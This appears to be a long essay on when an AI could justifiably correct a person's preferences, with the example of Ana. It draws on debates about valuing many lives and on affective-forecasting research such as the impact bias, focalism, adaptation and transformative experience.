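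Suppose that value is the square root of the number of people alive, N. Saving k people who would otherwise die then adds:

√(N + k) − √N = k ÷ (√(N + k) + √N) ≈ k ÷ (2√N)

The approximation works because k is tiny compared with N, so the two square roots in the denominator are almost equal and the gain is almost exactly proportional to k. With N at 8 billion, saving a hundred people is worth about 99.9999997 times as much as saving one. If Ana offered $10 to save one life, she would have to value saving a hundred at $1,000, to within a fraction of a cent.

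Ana's $10 already reflects what one more life is worth to her at a population of 8 billion, where value grows slowly. It grows equally slowly for all hundred people, so the slow growth doesn't mean that further lives should hardly count. Other smooth curves give the same result unless they bend sharply at exactly today's population.

The value of each additional life falls off quickly only if Ana counts just the lives she saves herself, so that her count starts at zero. If value grows with the square root of that count, she would offer ten times as much for 100 people as for one, or $100, which is still far more than $12. Her actual offers have an elasticity of about 0.04, which would make the first person worth $10 to her and the other 99 about two cents each.

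The diminishing value of money does not explain the gap either. Suppose Ana has $2,000 to spend this month, and each cut of half a percent in what she has left hurts her equally. Giving $10 is one such cut. A hundred of them would hurt a hundred times as much and total about $790, so she might reasonably give less than $1,000, but not as little as $12.

Counting only one's own rescues may be hard to endorse after careful thought. Yudkowsky imagines two deaf children asleep on a railway track. A bystander drags one clear, then stops to sip a drink as the train approaches the other, explaining that he has already done an immeasurably good deed. Few people would accept this excuse. Counting this way also makes the value of a life depend on who saves it. If Ana and a neighbour save one child each, both children count in full. If Ana saves both, the second counts for a small fraction of the first,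 although the outcome for the children is the same.

The rule makes more sense if Ana cares mainly about her own conduct. She may believe she has a duty to help and that saving one person fulfils it. Or she may want to be a generous person, and saving a hundred lives does not make someone a hundred times as generous. Yudkowsky rejects both ideas as guides to saving lives, but a person can hold either without contradiction. If Ana holds either one, $12 is what she thinks a decent person would give, and an AI would be wrong to record it as the value she places on a hundred lives.

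### Taurek and limited aggregation

Some philosophers deny that saving more people is better in itself. In *Should the Numbers Count?*, Taurek (1977) imagines a limited supply of a life-saving drug, all of which David needs to survive, while five other people need only a fifth of it each (Lawlor, 2006, *Taurek, numbers and probabilities*). Most people would save the five. Taurek would toss a coin, because this gives all six an equal chance. Each outcome is better for those it saves, but Taurek does not accept that either is better overall. Barnett (2021), in *Save the Five*, sees this as a challenge to justify a belief that most of us take for granted.

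One argument for Taurek's position is that nobody could complain if a rescuer saved one stranger instead of three. In a choice between two people, neither could object to losing a fair coin toss, so it seems that none of the three could object either. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Saving the Many or the Few* (2022) replies that each of the three could object that the rescuer did not properly value her life. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon supports a similar answer with a case that starts with one stranger on each side. If another stranger joins one side and the rescuer still tosses a coin, the new person's life has made no difference to the decision.

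Taurek also argues that because a man may save his own arm instead of a stranger's life, a third party may make the same choice on his behalf, unless it is wrong to care as much about the man's welfare as he does himself. Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, replies that we may care about someone that much, but that person would then be someone we love deeply. In Taurek's case, the third party is choosing between strangers.

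If Taurek is right that different people's claims cannot be added together, Ana has no reason to make a larger sacrifice for a hundred strangers than for one of them. Her nearly equal offers would make sense, although $10 might still be too little for either. But she should then be willing to toss a coin between saving one person and saving a hundred if both cost the same. A 2019 essay from Oxford University Press calls someone who wants to help people but does not care how many an "innumerate altruist", and argues that such a person acts wrongly in saving one stranger instead of two.

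If Ana would always save the hundred, she does not share Taurek's view. She could treat numbers as a tie-breaker, using them to choose between rescues that cost the same but seeing hardly any reason to pay more to save more people. That would fit her offers, but she would also have to refuse to pay a few extra dollars to save 99 more people. Many people who give as Ana does would probably find this hard to accept once someone pointed it out.

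Limited aggregation is a compromise between always adding up people's claims and never doing so. On this view, we should save one person from death before sparing any number of people a very minor harm, but preventing enough people from becoming permanently bedridden can matter more than preventing one death. Voorhoeve (2017), in *Why one should count only claims with which one can sympathize*, proposes that we should count a person's claim only if we could sympathize with their wish to put it ahead of the strongest competing claim. We can sympathize with someone who would save their own ability to walk before a stranger's life, but not with someone who would let a stranger die to avoid a headache. Voorhoeve also reports a survey in which a substantial majority made judgements of this kind.

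Each of the hundred people Ana could save faces death, so every claim passes Voorhoeve's test, and limited aggregation gives her no reason to treat a hundred deaths like one. It does rule out adding up headaches until they outweigh a life, which is another correction an AI might make. Yudkowsky goes further and would let one person be tortured for fifty years to keep specks of dust out of the eyes of an unimaginably large number of people.

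The usual argument for this conclusion takes small steps. It seems better to torture one person for fifty years than many people for forty-nine, and better to torture those people for forty-nine years than a far larger number for forty-eight. Repeating the comparison eventually leads to dust specks, so anyone who accepts every step but still prefers the specks to the torture has circular preferences. Defenders of limited aggregation have to reject one of the steps. They also face what Joe Horton calls a "fatal dilemma". Hart, in *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*, explains that some versions of the view allow a losing group to overtake a winning one even when the winning group gains more and stronger claims. Other versions allow two losing groups to win once they are combined, even against the two winning groups combined. Hart argues that this does not defeat the view.

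### Tiny chances of vast payoffs

Strict multiplication has an awkward consequence when the numbers are enormous, a problem known as Pascal's mugging. Suppose a stranger asks Ana for $10 and promises to use unheard-of powers to save 10^30 people. Ana thinks there is a one in 10^15 chance that this is true. Multiplying the two gives an expected 10^15 lives saved, so she should pay. If she puts the chance lower, the stranger can promise to save more people.

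One remedy is to limit value, for example by assuming that no number of lives can be worth more than 10 billion times as much as one life. At the same odds, the stranger's promise is then worth at most 10^10 × 10^−15, or a hundred-thousandth of a life. At $10 a life, that is a hundredth of a cent, whatever number the stranger names.

A limit also changes the answer when the chances are not tiny. Suppose the choice is between a future certain to contain 10^100 flourishing people and a gamble with a 10 percent chance of a hundred times as many and a 90 percent chance of none. The expected number of people is ten times higher with the gamble, so someone who strictly multiplies numbers by probabilities would take it. Someone else can understand this and still refuse to accept a 90 percent chance that no one will exist.

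None of this helps Ana justify $12. Under one simple rule with an upper limit B, the value of n lives is B × (1 − e^(−n/B)). If B is 10 billion, a hundred lives are worth about 99.9999995 times as much as one. The limit has little effect until the number of lives reaches hundreds of millions.

Limits also have drawbacks. In the discussion of *It's Better To Save Infinite Shrimp From Torture*, a commenter suggests that any number of shrimp should count for no more than five years of healthy human life. Once the total is close to this limit, the suffering of any number of additional shrimp hardly matters. A similar objection in the discussion is that giving each shrimp an infinitesimal value would justify torturing 10^10,000,000 of them to prolong one person's life by a second.

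### When are Ana's offers a mistake?

Ana clearly makes an error if she wanted to help in proportion to the number of lives saved and misjudged the amount. Suppose she believes that every life counts equally, decides that she would give $10 to save one, and offers $12 for a hundred only because the two situations felt alike. By her own standard, the $12 is too low. If she had first decided that $12 was right for a hundred, she would need to lower the $10 instead.

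She makes another clear error if she has a fixed sum to give, wants to save as many people as possible, and picks a charity that saves fewer. This is an error even if she doesn't value lives in exact proportion to their number, because preferring more survivors is enough. An AI could therefore recommend that her next $12 go to the charity that saves a hundred, without deciding whether she ought to give $1,000.

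Her offers are not an error if she gives to do her part or knowingly for the satisfaction of giving, or if she has considered the matter and agrees with Taurek. Others may think she cares too little about strangers, but this is a moral disagreement, and she has not overlooked a fact or miscalculated.

Often Ana will have no settled standard. She may think that every life counts equally, that $10 is a reasonable amount to give for one, and that $12 is plenty for people she will never meet. She cannot keep all three beliefs, and arithmetic doesn't determine which one she should give up. Her reaction when someone points out the conflict is useful evidence, as is any wish to care more than she does. Such a wish would support raising her $12, but she might settle on a figure well below $1,000.

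## How wrong are people about their future feelings?

Ana wants the job in another city because she expects to be much happier there for years. People are usually right about whether an event will please or upset them, but they tend to overestimate how much it will change their general happiness, especially when the event is bad.

The Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting* (2025) divides the impact bias into an intensity bias and a durability bias. Ana would show the intensity bias if she expected delight but felt only mild pleasure, and the durability bias if she expected the delight to last three years but it lasted three weeks.

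### Life after a tenure decision

Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues (1998), in *Immune Neglect*, asked 33 assistant professors at the University of Texas at Austin how happy they would be, on a scale from 1 to 7, at various times in the ten years after getting or being refused tenure (a permanent academic post). The researchers also asked 67 former assistant professors, whose tenure decisions lay up to ten years in the past, how happy they were now.

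| Time since decision | Outcome | Predicted happiness | Reported happiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| First five years | Tenure | 5.90 | 5.24 (25 people) |
| First five years | No tenure | 3.42 | 4.71 (7 people) |
| Years six to ten | Tenure | 5.65 | 5.82 (22 people) |
| Years six to ten | No tenure | 4.97 | 5.23 (13 people) |

The assistant professors expected tenure to make a difference of about 2.5 points in the first five years. The actual difference between those who got it and those who did not was about 0.5. For the later years, the professors expected a difference of 0.7, close to the actual 0.6.

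Academics with tenure were somewhat happier in both periods than those who missed out, but the samples were too small to tell whether the difference was real. Psychologists sometimes summarize this study as showing that those with tenure were no happier. The forecasts and the reports also came from different people. Academics who would have been most upset by a refusal may have worked hardest to avoid one, which would leave less sensitive people in the group without tenure.

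To avoid this problem, Gilbert and colleagues surveyed the same people before and after an election. On the day of the 1994 Texas governor's election, 57 voters predicted how happy they would be a month after a win or a loss, and the researchers reached 25 of them a month later. Supporters of Ann Richards, who lost, had rated their happiness at 5.00 before the result and expected it to fall to 4.07, but they reported 5.33. Supporters of the winner, George W. Bush, were about as happy as they had predicted.

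Students made a similar mistake about break-ups. Those who had never been through one expected their happiness to be 3.89 two months afterwards, but students who had broken up with someone in the past two months averaged 5.42. Single students correctly predicted how happy people in relationships were. Across the three studies, people overestimated the effect of bad events far more than the effect of good ones.

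### Overlooking one's own coping

Gilbert and colleagues attribute the difference between good and bad events to how people cope with bad ones. After a disappointment, people find reasons to think it was not so bad, or that they never really wanted what they lost. The researchers call these habits the psychological immune system and the failure to anticipate them immune neglect. People rarely notice themselves doing this, and noticing can spoil the effect, so past experience does not teach them to expect it.

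The Texas voters showed signs of this kind of coping. Before the election, Richards's supporters rated Bush 2.93 out of 7 as a future governor and expected their opinion to stay the same if he won. A month after he won, they rated him 3.60. He had not yet taken office, so his performance as governor could not explain the rise.

In a laboratory experiment, students considered how they would feel if they learned they had the worst of three personality types. Some heard that this verdict came from a computer program, which would be easy to dismiss, and others that it came from a team of highly skilled clinicians. In this and similar experiments, people expected bad news to hurt for just as long when it was easy to explain away as when it was not.

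If Ana is overestimating the benefits of the move, immune neglect cannot be the cause, because people work to reduce distress but do not usually work to reduce pleasure.

### Attention fixed on one difference

When people imagine a future event, they forget what else will be going on. Psychologists call this focalism. A football fan who pictures the days after a big win leaves out the essay that is due or the car that needs repairing. Focalism applies to good events as well as bad ones, and Wilson and Gilbert (2005) suspect that it is a common cause of the impact bias.

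In *Focalism*, Wilson, Wheatley and colleagues (2000) tested this with 27 football fans at the University of Virginia, two months before a game. Some fans first filled in a diary page for the Monday after the game, estimating the hours they would spend on ten everyday activities and writing down what they would be doing each hour. Everyone then predicted their general happiness after a win and after a loss on a nine-point scale.

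Virginia won. Fans who had not filled in the diary had expected to be 1.43 points above their usual happiness the day after a win, but were 0.14 below it. Fans who had filled it in had expected to be only 0.08 above and were 0.54 below. The diary cut the average error from 1.57 points to 0.62. With so few people, the difference between the two groups' errors was only marginally significant, but an earlier experiment with 88 fans had also found that the diary made forecasts less extreme.

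Fans also thought about football much less than one might expect. In another season, Wilson and colleagues asked students early in the week what had been on their minds that day. Of the 283 answers given after weekends with a game, three mentioned the game.

Schkade and Kahneman (1998) studied a situation closer to Ana's in *Does Living in California Make People Happy?* They surveyed 1,993 students at two universities in California and two in the Midwest. Some rated their own satisfaction with life from −5 to +5, and others rated how satisfied a student who shared their values and interests would be at one of the other universities.

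Students in California and the Midwest differed by 0.01 points in overall satisfaction, after adjustment for differences such as ethnicity. Yet Midwestern students expected someone like them to be 0.57 points more satisfied in California, and Californian students expected a difference of 0.64.

The students were right that Californians enjoyed their climate more. Satisfaction with the winter weather differed by about four points. But they wrongly assumed that the weather would greatly affect how people felt about their lives as a whole. Students also rated climate as more important for someone in the other region than for someone in their own, presumably because it stood out only when comparing the two places.

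None of these students was predicting how their own move would turn out, and the study did not follow anyone who moved. Still, it suggests that Ana should be wary of giving too much weight to the most obvious differences between the new city and her present one. She will notice the sea or the theatres when she visits, but on most working days she will be thinking about something else.

### The moods of dialysis patients

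People may also misjudge serious illness. Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues (2005), in *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis*, studied 49 people with kidney failure who needed a machine to filter their blood for about three hours, three times a week. The researchers matched each patient with a healthy person of the same sex and race and similar age and education.

Everyone carried a handheld computer for a week. It beeped at random about every 90 minutes, and they recorded their mood at that moment from −2 (very unpleasant) to 2 (very pleasant). This method doesn't rely on memory, and it makes it harder for patients to present the week as a whole as happier than it was.

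| | Patients | Healthy people |
|---|---|---|
| Average mood during the week | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Mood they imagined on dialysis | 0.63 | −0.38 |
| Mood they imagined had they never been ill | 1.16 | not asked |

Healthy people expected life on dialysis to be unpleasant on average, but patients' average mood was pleasant. The difference between the two groups' actual moods was not statistically significant, though a study of this size could easily have missed a difference smaller than about 0.23. Patients were also wrong to think they would have been much happier had they never fallen ill, since the mood they imagined was well above the one healthy people reported.

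Only 35 percent of the eligible patients agreed to take part, and they might have been happier than those who declined. To check, Riis and colleagues gave a short questionnaire to patients who had declined, and their answers averaged 0.74. Patients might also have lowered their standards, calling a feeling "very pleasant" that a healthy person would call "slightly pleasant". The researchers think this unlikely, because the gap between patients' and healthy people's ratings had persisted in other studies with more clearly defined scales.

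### Projecting the present state

People also expect their future tastes to be more like their current ones than they will be, an error called projection bias. A shopper who has just eaten buys too little for the week, and a hungry one buys too much. Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2003) expressed this as a formula. Let u(c, s) be the utility a person gets from having c while in state s, where a state might be hunger, a mood or being used to something. A person who is now in state s₀ and will later be in state s₁ predicts:

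predicted utility = (1 − α) × u(c, s₁) + α × u(c, s₀)

The number α measures the bias. At 0, the person predicts their future utility correctly. At 1, they assume they will feel exactly as they would now.

Suppose Ana is thinking of renting a large flat in the new city. Compared with the cramped one she is used to, the extra space would give her 10 units of enjoyment a day at first, but only 4 once she has got used to it. If α is 0.5, she predicts:

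0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 10 = 7

If the higher rent means giving up other pleasures worth 6 units a day, she will take the flat and, once she has settled in, be 2 units a day worse off. Subtracting her true future utility from her prediction gives the size of her error:

α × [u(c, s₀) − u(c, s₁)] = 0.5 × (10 − 4) = 3

Projection bias can also make people underestimate how much they will value something. If Ana has just had a big lunch, dinner might be worth 2 to her now and 10 by the evening. With the same α, she predicts that it will be worth 6, and she may not buy any food. An AI that corrected every forecast downwards would make this mistake worse.

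The remedy also differs from the one for focalism. Filling in a diary of ordinary days would not make Ana hungry, but she could wait to shop until she was. She cannot get used to a flat before renting it, though she could rent one for a few months before signing a long lease.

### What did people think the question meant?

In a typical forecasting study, researchers ask people to imagine an event and predict how happy they will be "in general" some time later. When the time comes, the researchers ask the same people how happy they are, without mentioning the event. In *Accuracy and Artifact* (2012), Levine, Lench and colleagues argued that many people misunderstand the first question and predict how they will feel when they think about the event. Their forecasts then look exaggerated because the researchers compare them with answers to a different question.

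Three weeks before the 2008 US presidential election, 394 students who favoured Barack Obama or John McCain predicted how happy they would be if Obama won. Half predicted their happiness in general, and half predicted how happy they would feel about the victory. The wording made almost no difference. Obama's supporters averaged 7.43 out of 9 on the general question and 7.50 on the specific one.

The wording of the question mattered a great deal after the election. Among students asked how happy they were in general, McCain's supporters were 1.44 standard deviations happier than they had predicted, and Obama's supporters were 0.48 standard deviations less happy. Among those asked how happy they were about Obama's victory, McCain's supporters had predicted accurately, and Obama's supporters were slightly happier than they had expected.

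Levine and colleagues also asked people how they had understood the general question. In a similar survey about the next election, at least three quarters said they had thought it was about the result. The specific answer options repeated more words from the question, which may have encouraged people to choose them. But the people who chose them had already predicted stronger feelings.

In another experiment, students predicted how they would feel after an exam. Some were first asked how they would feel about their grade and whether it would affect their overall mood, which made the meaning of the general question clearer. These students did not overestimate their reaction to getting the grade they expected or a better one. They still overestimated their reaction to a worse grade, but their error was about a third the size of the other students' error.

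Levine and colleagues then combined 84 studies with 9,870 participants. In *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013), Wilson and Gilbert objected that this review omitted studies that contradicted its claim, used a faulty classification, miscoded some results, and averaged together conditions meant to have opposite effects. The table compares the original estimates with Wilson and Gilbert's recalculations, both as Levine, Lench and colleagues report them in their reply, *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive* (2013). The figures are in standard deviations, and positive values mean that people overestimated their feelings.

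| What people reported | Levine and colleagues | Wilson and Gilbert |
|---|---|---|
| General feelings, after a delay | 0.80 | |
| General feelings, straight after the event | 0.16 | |
| Feelings about the event, after a delay | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| Feelings about the event, straight after it | −0.01 | 0.50, or 0.35 without disputed studies |

By Wilson and Gilbert's figures, people also overestimate how strongly they will feel about the event itself. Levine and colleagues reply that each of the two recalculated rows is based on only seven studies. They add that the error is still significantly larger for general feelings after a delay, even when they exclude the conditions designed to reduce the error.

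The two sides also disagreed about what counts as a delay. In one of Gilbert's experiments, people read about a child's death, then answered a few questions about how well written the story was before rating their feelings. Levine and colleagues classed this as a delay. Wilson and Gilbert thought that made no sense, since readers would obviously still have the story in mind.

Levine and colleagues tested this with a similar article. On average, people who had read only a summary predicted that their distress after reading the whole story would be 4.92 on a nine-point scale. People who read the whole story and rated their feelings immediately averaged 4.33, which was not significantly lower. But the average was 3.41 among people who first answered the questions about the writing, and 2.93 among people who first watched a neutral two-minute video. Feelings can evidently fade within minutes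 once people turn to something else.

Both sides accept that people overestimate how much events will affect their general happiness. They disagree about how large that error is, and about whether people also misjudge how they will feel when the event is on their minds. The dialysis study is less open to Levine's objection than most studies. Healthy people had to estimate what share of a typical week they would spend in each mood, and that is hard to mistake for a question about how they would feel when thinking about dialysis.

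People can have strong feelings about an event while their everyday mood is ordinary. Levine and colleagues describe a study by Whalen and colleagues in which people recorded their emotions in electronic diaries before and after the attacks of 11 September 2001. A few months after the attacks, their day-to-day emotions were no different from before, but they felt intensely sad, anxious and angry when asked about the attacks. Doré and colleagues (2016) used ten years of data on reactions to the same attacks and found that people predicted their later feelings about the attacks well.

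People also seem to predict their feelings about small events more accurately than their feelings about large ones. *Why do we overestimate our emotional reactions to future events?* (The Decision Lab) describes two studies from 2026 in which Moeck and colleagues asked people to record their feelings in daily life. Participants predicted fairly well how ordinary days and everyday unpleasant events would feel, with smaller errors than researchers have found for major events.

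When Ana says she will be delighted about the new job, she may therefore be right about how she will feel whenever she thinks about it. An AI would need to ask her separately what she expects an average week to be like. Reducing everyone's forecasts by the same proportion would not correct her answer either. Levine and colleagues cite Mathieu and Gosling's review of 16 studies, in which the correlation between predicted and actual feelings averaged only 0.28. A uniform reduction might fix the average error, but it would leave that correlation unchanged, so it would not help identify which people will be happier than others.

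### Adaptation is often incomplete

People can overestimate how much an event will hurt them and still suffer a lasting loss. Popular accounts often suggest instead that people get used to almost anything. They commonly cite a 1978 study in which Brickman, Coates and Janoff-Bulman found that lottery winners, people paralysed in accidents and a comparison group differed less in happiness than most people would expect.

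The best evidence on adaptation comes from panel surveys, which question the same people every year and so record how satisfied they were before an event as well as after it. Richard Lucas (2007) used a German panel to follow 679 people who acquired a long-term disability, for an average of about seven years before it began and seven years after. Their life satisfaction dropped and then recovered little. He found the same pattern in a British panel.

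Unemployment can also have a lasting effect on life satisfaction. Lucas, Clark and colleagues (2004) analysed 15 years of data on more than 24,000 Germans. People who lost their jobs became much less satisfied and then partly recovered, but on average they did not return to their earlier level, even after finding new work.

The dialysis study seems to point the other way, but Riis and colleagues had no record of how their patients felt before they became ill. The patients may have been unusually cheerful before their illness, or dialysis may be easier to live with than many disabilities. Riis and colleagues themselves say there are undoubtedly circumstances to which people cannot adapt. An AI would badly mislead someone facing a serious disability if it promised a full return to their old level of happiness.

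### What makes forecasts better?

Focalism is the easiest of these errors to reduce. Ana could do what the football fans did and describe, hour by hour, an ordinary Tuesday in the new city a year and a half after the move. Most of the description would cover her commute, laundry and evening television, and much of the day would resemble a Tuesday at home.

Asking people who are already in the situation can help with all three errors, because their reports reflect any coping, distraction and adaptation. Gilbert, Killingsworth and colleagues (2009) tested this with speed dates. Women predicted how much they would enjoy a five-minute date with a man more accurately when they knew only how much another woman had enjoyed meeting him than when they had seen his photograph and profile. Most people expected the opposite, so Ana might need persuading to trust a stranger's report over her own imagination.

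Knowing someone in the situation seems to have a similar effect. Schkade and Kahneman asked 119 students how often people with paraplegia are in good and bad moods. Students who had never known anyone with paraplegia guessed that bad moods took up 43 percent of the time and good moods 32 percent. Those with a paraplegic friend or relative guessed 20 percent for bad moods and 53 percent for good ones.

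The dialysis patients described their own moods accurately but were wrong about how happy they would have been without the illness. Ana should therefore ask people who moved to the city a few years ago how their days feel now, not how much the move improved their lives.

Even accurate reports can mislead Ana if the people who gave them differ from her. Those who disliked the city may have left, and those who stayed may care more about the sea or less about being near their families. An AI with access to suitable records could look for people who resembled Ana before they moved and compare their moods before and after. That would give her a better estimate of how happy the job would make her, although she may have reasons to take it other than happiness.

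## Does a better forecast of feelings give a better preference?

A wrong forecast of feelings is a false belief, and for some choices correcting it is no more controversial than telling Fred which box holds the diamond. It can be more controversial for other choices, because people choose things for reasons other than happiness, and a new situation can change what they care about as well as how they feel.

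### Correcting Ana's forecast

Suppose Ana expects the new job to raise her happiness by 2 points on a ten-point scale. An AI estimates a gain of 0.5, based on people like her who made similar moves. Moving would take her away from her sister, and she would give up 1 point of happiness to stay nearby.

| | Happiness | Her sister | Other reasons | Total | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's own forecast | +2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | Move |
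| Corrected forecast | +0.5 | −1 | 0 | −0.5 | Stay |
| Corrected forecast, if she also wants the challenge | +0.5 | −1 | +1 | +0.5 | Move |
| Corrected forecast, counting only happiness | +0.5 | ignored | ignored | +0.5 | Move |

In the second and third rows, the AI replaces Ana's belief but keeps her weights, meaning how much she cares about her happiness, her sister and the challenge. The correction reverses her choice in only one of those rows. In the last row, the AI also discards her weights and then advises her to leave her sister for a gain she considers too small.

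The AI does not need a precise forecast to follow this rule. If Ana has no other reasons to move, she should go only if the job would make her happier by more than 1 point. The AI can tell her this and show her the evidence that the gain is probably smaller.

It also has to check every forecast that affects the decision. The 1 point for her sister is also a forecast if it measures how unhappy Ana expects to be without her, and people tend to overestimate the effect of bad events more than the effect of good ones. If the true figure were 0.3, moving would again score higher, by 0.2. But if Ana wants to be near her sister whether or not it makes her happier, evidence about feelings gives the AI no reason to reduce the figure.

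### Choosing to be less happy

*Back to Bentham?* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997) distinguishes an outcome's decision utility, which is the weight it has in a decision, from its experienced utility, which is how good or bad it feels. In its example, a patient with memory loss owns two toasters, one of which gives him a painful shock. He forgets the shock by the next morning, so he doesn't mind which toaster he uses. The toasters have the same decision utility for him but very different experienced utilities. Correcting his choice is easy to defend, because he has no other reason to prefer either toaster.

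Most important choices involve more than how the options would feel. In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?* (2012), Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues gave 2,699 people in the United States hypothetical choices. The respondents were patients in a Denver waiting room, members of a national telephone sample and students at Cornell University. One choice was between a job paying $80,000 with 7.5 hours of sleep a night and a job paying $140,000 with unusual hours and about 6 hours of sleep. Most respondents said both which option they would choose and which would make them happier.

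The two answers agreed 83 percent of the time. When they differed, they usually differed in the same direction. Among students who expected the two jobs to affect their happiness differently, 23 percent thought they would be happier with more sleep but chose the money, and only 1 percent did the reverse. The gap was larger when students chose between a career that followed their interests and a more practical one. Thirty-five percent expected to be happier following their interests but chose the practical career, and 3 percent did the reverse. When the choice was between an apple and an orange, only 5 percent gave two different answers.

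Students also compared the options on eleven other aspects of life. Expected happiness predicted their choices better than all eleven combined. But when students expected two options to make them equally happy, they tended to prefer the one that offered a greater sense of purpose, more control over their lives, a happier family or higher status. In the statistical model, an extra point for purpose had about a quarter of the effect of an extra point for happiness. These other aspects mattered most in the career choice, where including them raised the share of variation the model explained from 24 to 37 percent.

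These people already expected to be less happy with the option they chose, so an overly hopeful forecast does not explain their choices. The psychologist Christopher Hsee and his colleagues interpret similar results as a different mistake, in which people pay too much attention to things like salary when choosing and too little to how they will feel. The surveys give this some support. In all seven scenarios that set money against something else, people favoured money more when choosing than when judging which option would make them happier.

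When Benjamin and colleagues asked the students about any such mismatches in their answers, only 7 percent called them mistakes and 23 percent expected to regret them. Many explained that they had put their family or a long-term goal ahead of their own happiness.

People may fail to recognize their own mistakes, and nobody in the study had to take the job they picked. Asking the same person both questions may also have exaggerated the gap between the share choosing an option and the share expecting it to make them happier. That gap averaged 10.8 percentage points when the same people answered both questions and 7.4 when separate groups answered them. Even so, an AI that treated happiness as the only aim would overrule many choices that people stand by after someone points out the mismatch.

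### Should policy aim at experienced utility?

Kahneman argued that governments should judge policies by experienced utility. Loewenstein and Ubel (2008), in *Hedonic adaptation and the role of decision and experience utility*, explain why this is attractive. If we assume that whatever people choose is best for them, we can never find that they have chosen badly. Measuring their happiness gives us an independent test. It also lets us compare a person's life before and after their preferences change, for example through addiction, without deciding which preferences to count.

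Focalism and unforeseen adaptation also distort what people say they would pay or give up to avoid an illness. In *Interpretations of utility and their implications for the valuation of health*, Dolan and Kahneman argue that decision utility is therefore unlikely to provide meaningful information about what it is like to live in different states of health. Kahneman, who had spent years criticizing surveys about environmental damage, said in a 2007 lecture for the Office of Health Economics that valuing health raises a very similar problem.

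Loewenstein and Ubel agree that choices are an unreliable guide, but they reject happiness as a replacement. If people's moods largely recover after a spinal injury that leaves them unable to walk, a government that counted only moods would have little reason to pay to prevent such injuries. Almost everyone would find this unacceptable, including people who have these injuries. The objection is weaker where adaptation is incomplete, as Lucas found for long-term disability, because a happiness measure would then show a lasting loss. But even people whose moods recovered completely would still care whether they could walk.

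People also care about how the parts of their lives fit together. Loewenstein and other colleagues asked people to compare two patients, one of whom had a better final month, with less pain, more control and support for the family. Three quarters of respondents were willing, in at least one comparison, to shorten a healthy life for better care at the end. The median sacrifice for improving every aspect of care was 8.3 months. If the value of a life were the sum of its moments, improving one month would have to be worth more than eight healthy months.

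In *Hedonism and Welfare Economics*, the philosopher Daniel Hausman (2010) accepts that information about happiness can be useful. But he thinks the idea of happiness is too ambiguous, and the objections to equating it with welfare too serious, for economists to stop using preferences to measure welfare.

As a compromise, Loewenstein and Ubel propose that people learn how others in each situation actually feel, and then decide on whatever grounds they like. This is close to the rule for Ana. It works less well when the person's judgement depends on whether they have already lived through the situation.

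### Healthy people and patients

A colostomy is an opening in the abdomen through which waste passes into a bag. According to Loewenstein and Ubel, people who have one report moods similar to those of people who don't. But when researchers asked patients with colostomies to imagine that they had ten years left to live, half said they would give up at least 18 months of them to have normal bowels again.

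Patients do not seem to hide unhappiness from their doctors. Loewenstein, Ubel and their colleagues tested this by telephoning people with Parkinson's disease. They told some that the call came from their clinic, and others that it came from university researchers studying life satisfaction in the area. Both groups reported the same satisfaction.

Loewenstein and Ubel conclude that people value health for more than its effect on their mood, for instance because it lets them do more. But the dialysis patients in the study by Riis and colleagues greatly overestimated how happy they would have been without their illness. If patients with colostomies make the same mistake, they would be giving up some of those 18 months for happiness they would not gain.

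Two kinds of experiment help separate these explanations. In one, researchers asked people to recall good and bad events from their own lives and consider whether their feelings had faded faster than they had expected. This exercise raised their ratings of life with paraplegia or an amputation. But in a follow-up experiment on four health conditions, it had no significant effect on how much life people would give up, or what risk of death they would accept, to avoid each condition.

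*Sick but satisfied* (2013), by contrast, reports that people became more likely to prefer a long life in poor health to a shorter one in full health when the description of poor health added that the person was highly satisfied with their life or health. The description presented satisfaction as a fact, whereas the exercise left people to work out for themselves that they might adapt. People therefore do seem to care how an illness would feel, but a forecast may need to be explicit before it changes their choices.

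There are good reasons to trust patients over healthy people. Patients know what their days are like, while healthy people tend to imagine constant misery. *Adaptation and illness severity* (2023) connects this mistake with the "mere-difference" view of disability, which the philosopher Elizabeth Barnes defends. On this view, a disability makes someone different from most people but does not in itself make them worse off.

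A patient's judgement can also go wrong. *Whom should we ask?*, a 2020 review of this debate, includes the argument that patients may find it hard to admit how much they have lost. It also cites the philosopher Jonathan Wolff's discussion of the "happy slave", who is content and prefers slavery to freedom, but whose real interests are still harmed by slavery. Philosophers use the term "adaptive preferences" for wants that have shrunk to fit a person's limited options.

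This argument does not justify dismissing patients in general. The patients with colostomies are unlike the happy slave, because their moods recovered but they still wanted a cure. When people's wants do change, it matters whether they have found new things to value, like someone who takes up wheelchair basketball and makes new friends, or have only given something up, like someone who stops wanting to go out because wanting it hurts. Both may report being satisfied, so an AI would have to find out what had changed in each of their lives.

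The argument for following the healthy person is that they have to make the choice. They may care about running or privacy in a way that a contented patient no longer does. An AI can respect this by learning from patients how people feel living with the illness, and from the person making the decision how much each consideration matters to them. Neither group's overall rating of the illness is then enough by itself.

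People who have lived both with and without a condition don't necessarily judge it neutrally, although Mill's test suggests they are better judges than people who have known only one. *Systematic review of health state utility values* cites a study in which people whose colostomies had been reversed valued life with a colostomy 0.20 lower than current patients did, on a scale where 0 is death and 1 is full health. The former patients may have remembered it as worse than it was, or they may have got used to normal life again and come to judge by a different standard.

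### Transformative experiences

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that people cannot base some choices on imagining how each option would feel. An experience can teach a person something they could not have learned any other way, as when someone sees colour for the first time. It can also change what they most care about. Having a child often does both, and a serious illness might too.

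The first kind of change is a smaller problem for an AI than it may seem. Someone who has never had a child can't know what having one will be like, but they can still learn how satisfied similar parents are. That is enough to correct a forecast of happiness, but it doesn't give them the vivid grasp of the facts that Brandt and Railton had in mind.

A change in what the person cares about is harder to handle, because the rule for Ana holds her weights fixed and they may change. Suppose that after five years away, she would give up only 0.2 points of happiness to live near her sister. By her present weights, moving is worth −0.5. By her later weights, it is worth 0.5 − 0.2, or +0.3, so she would be glad she went. If she stayed, she would still be close to her sister and glad of that. She would approve of either choice afterwards, so she cannot use her later approval to decide between them.

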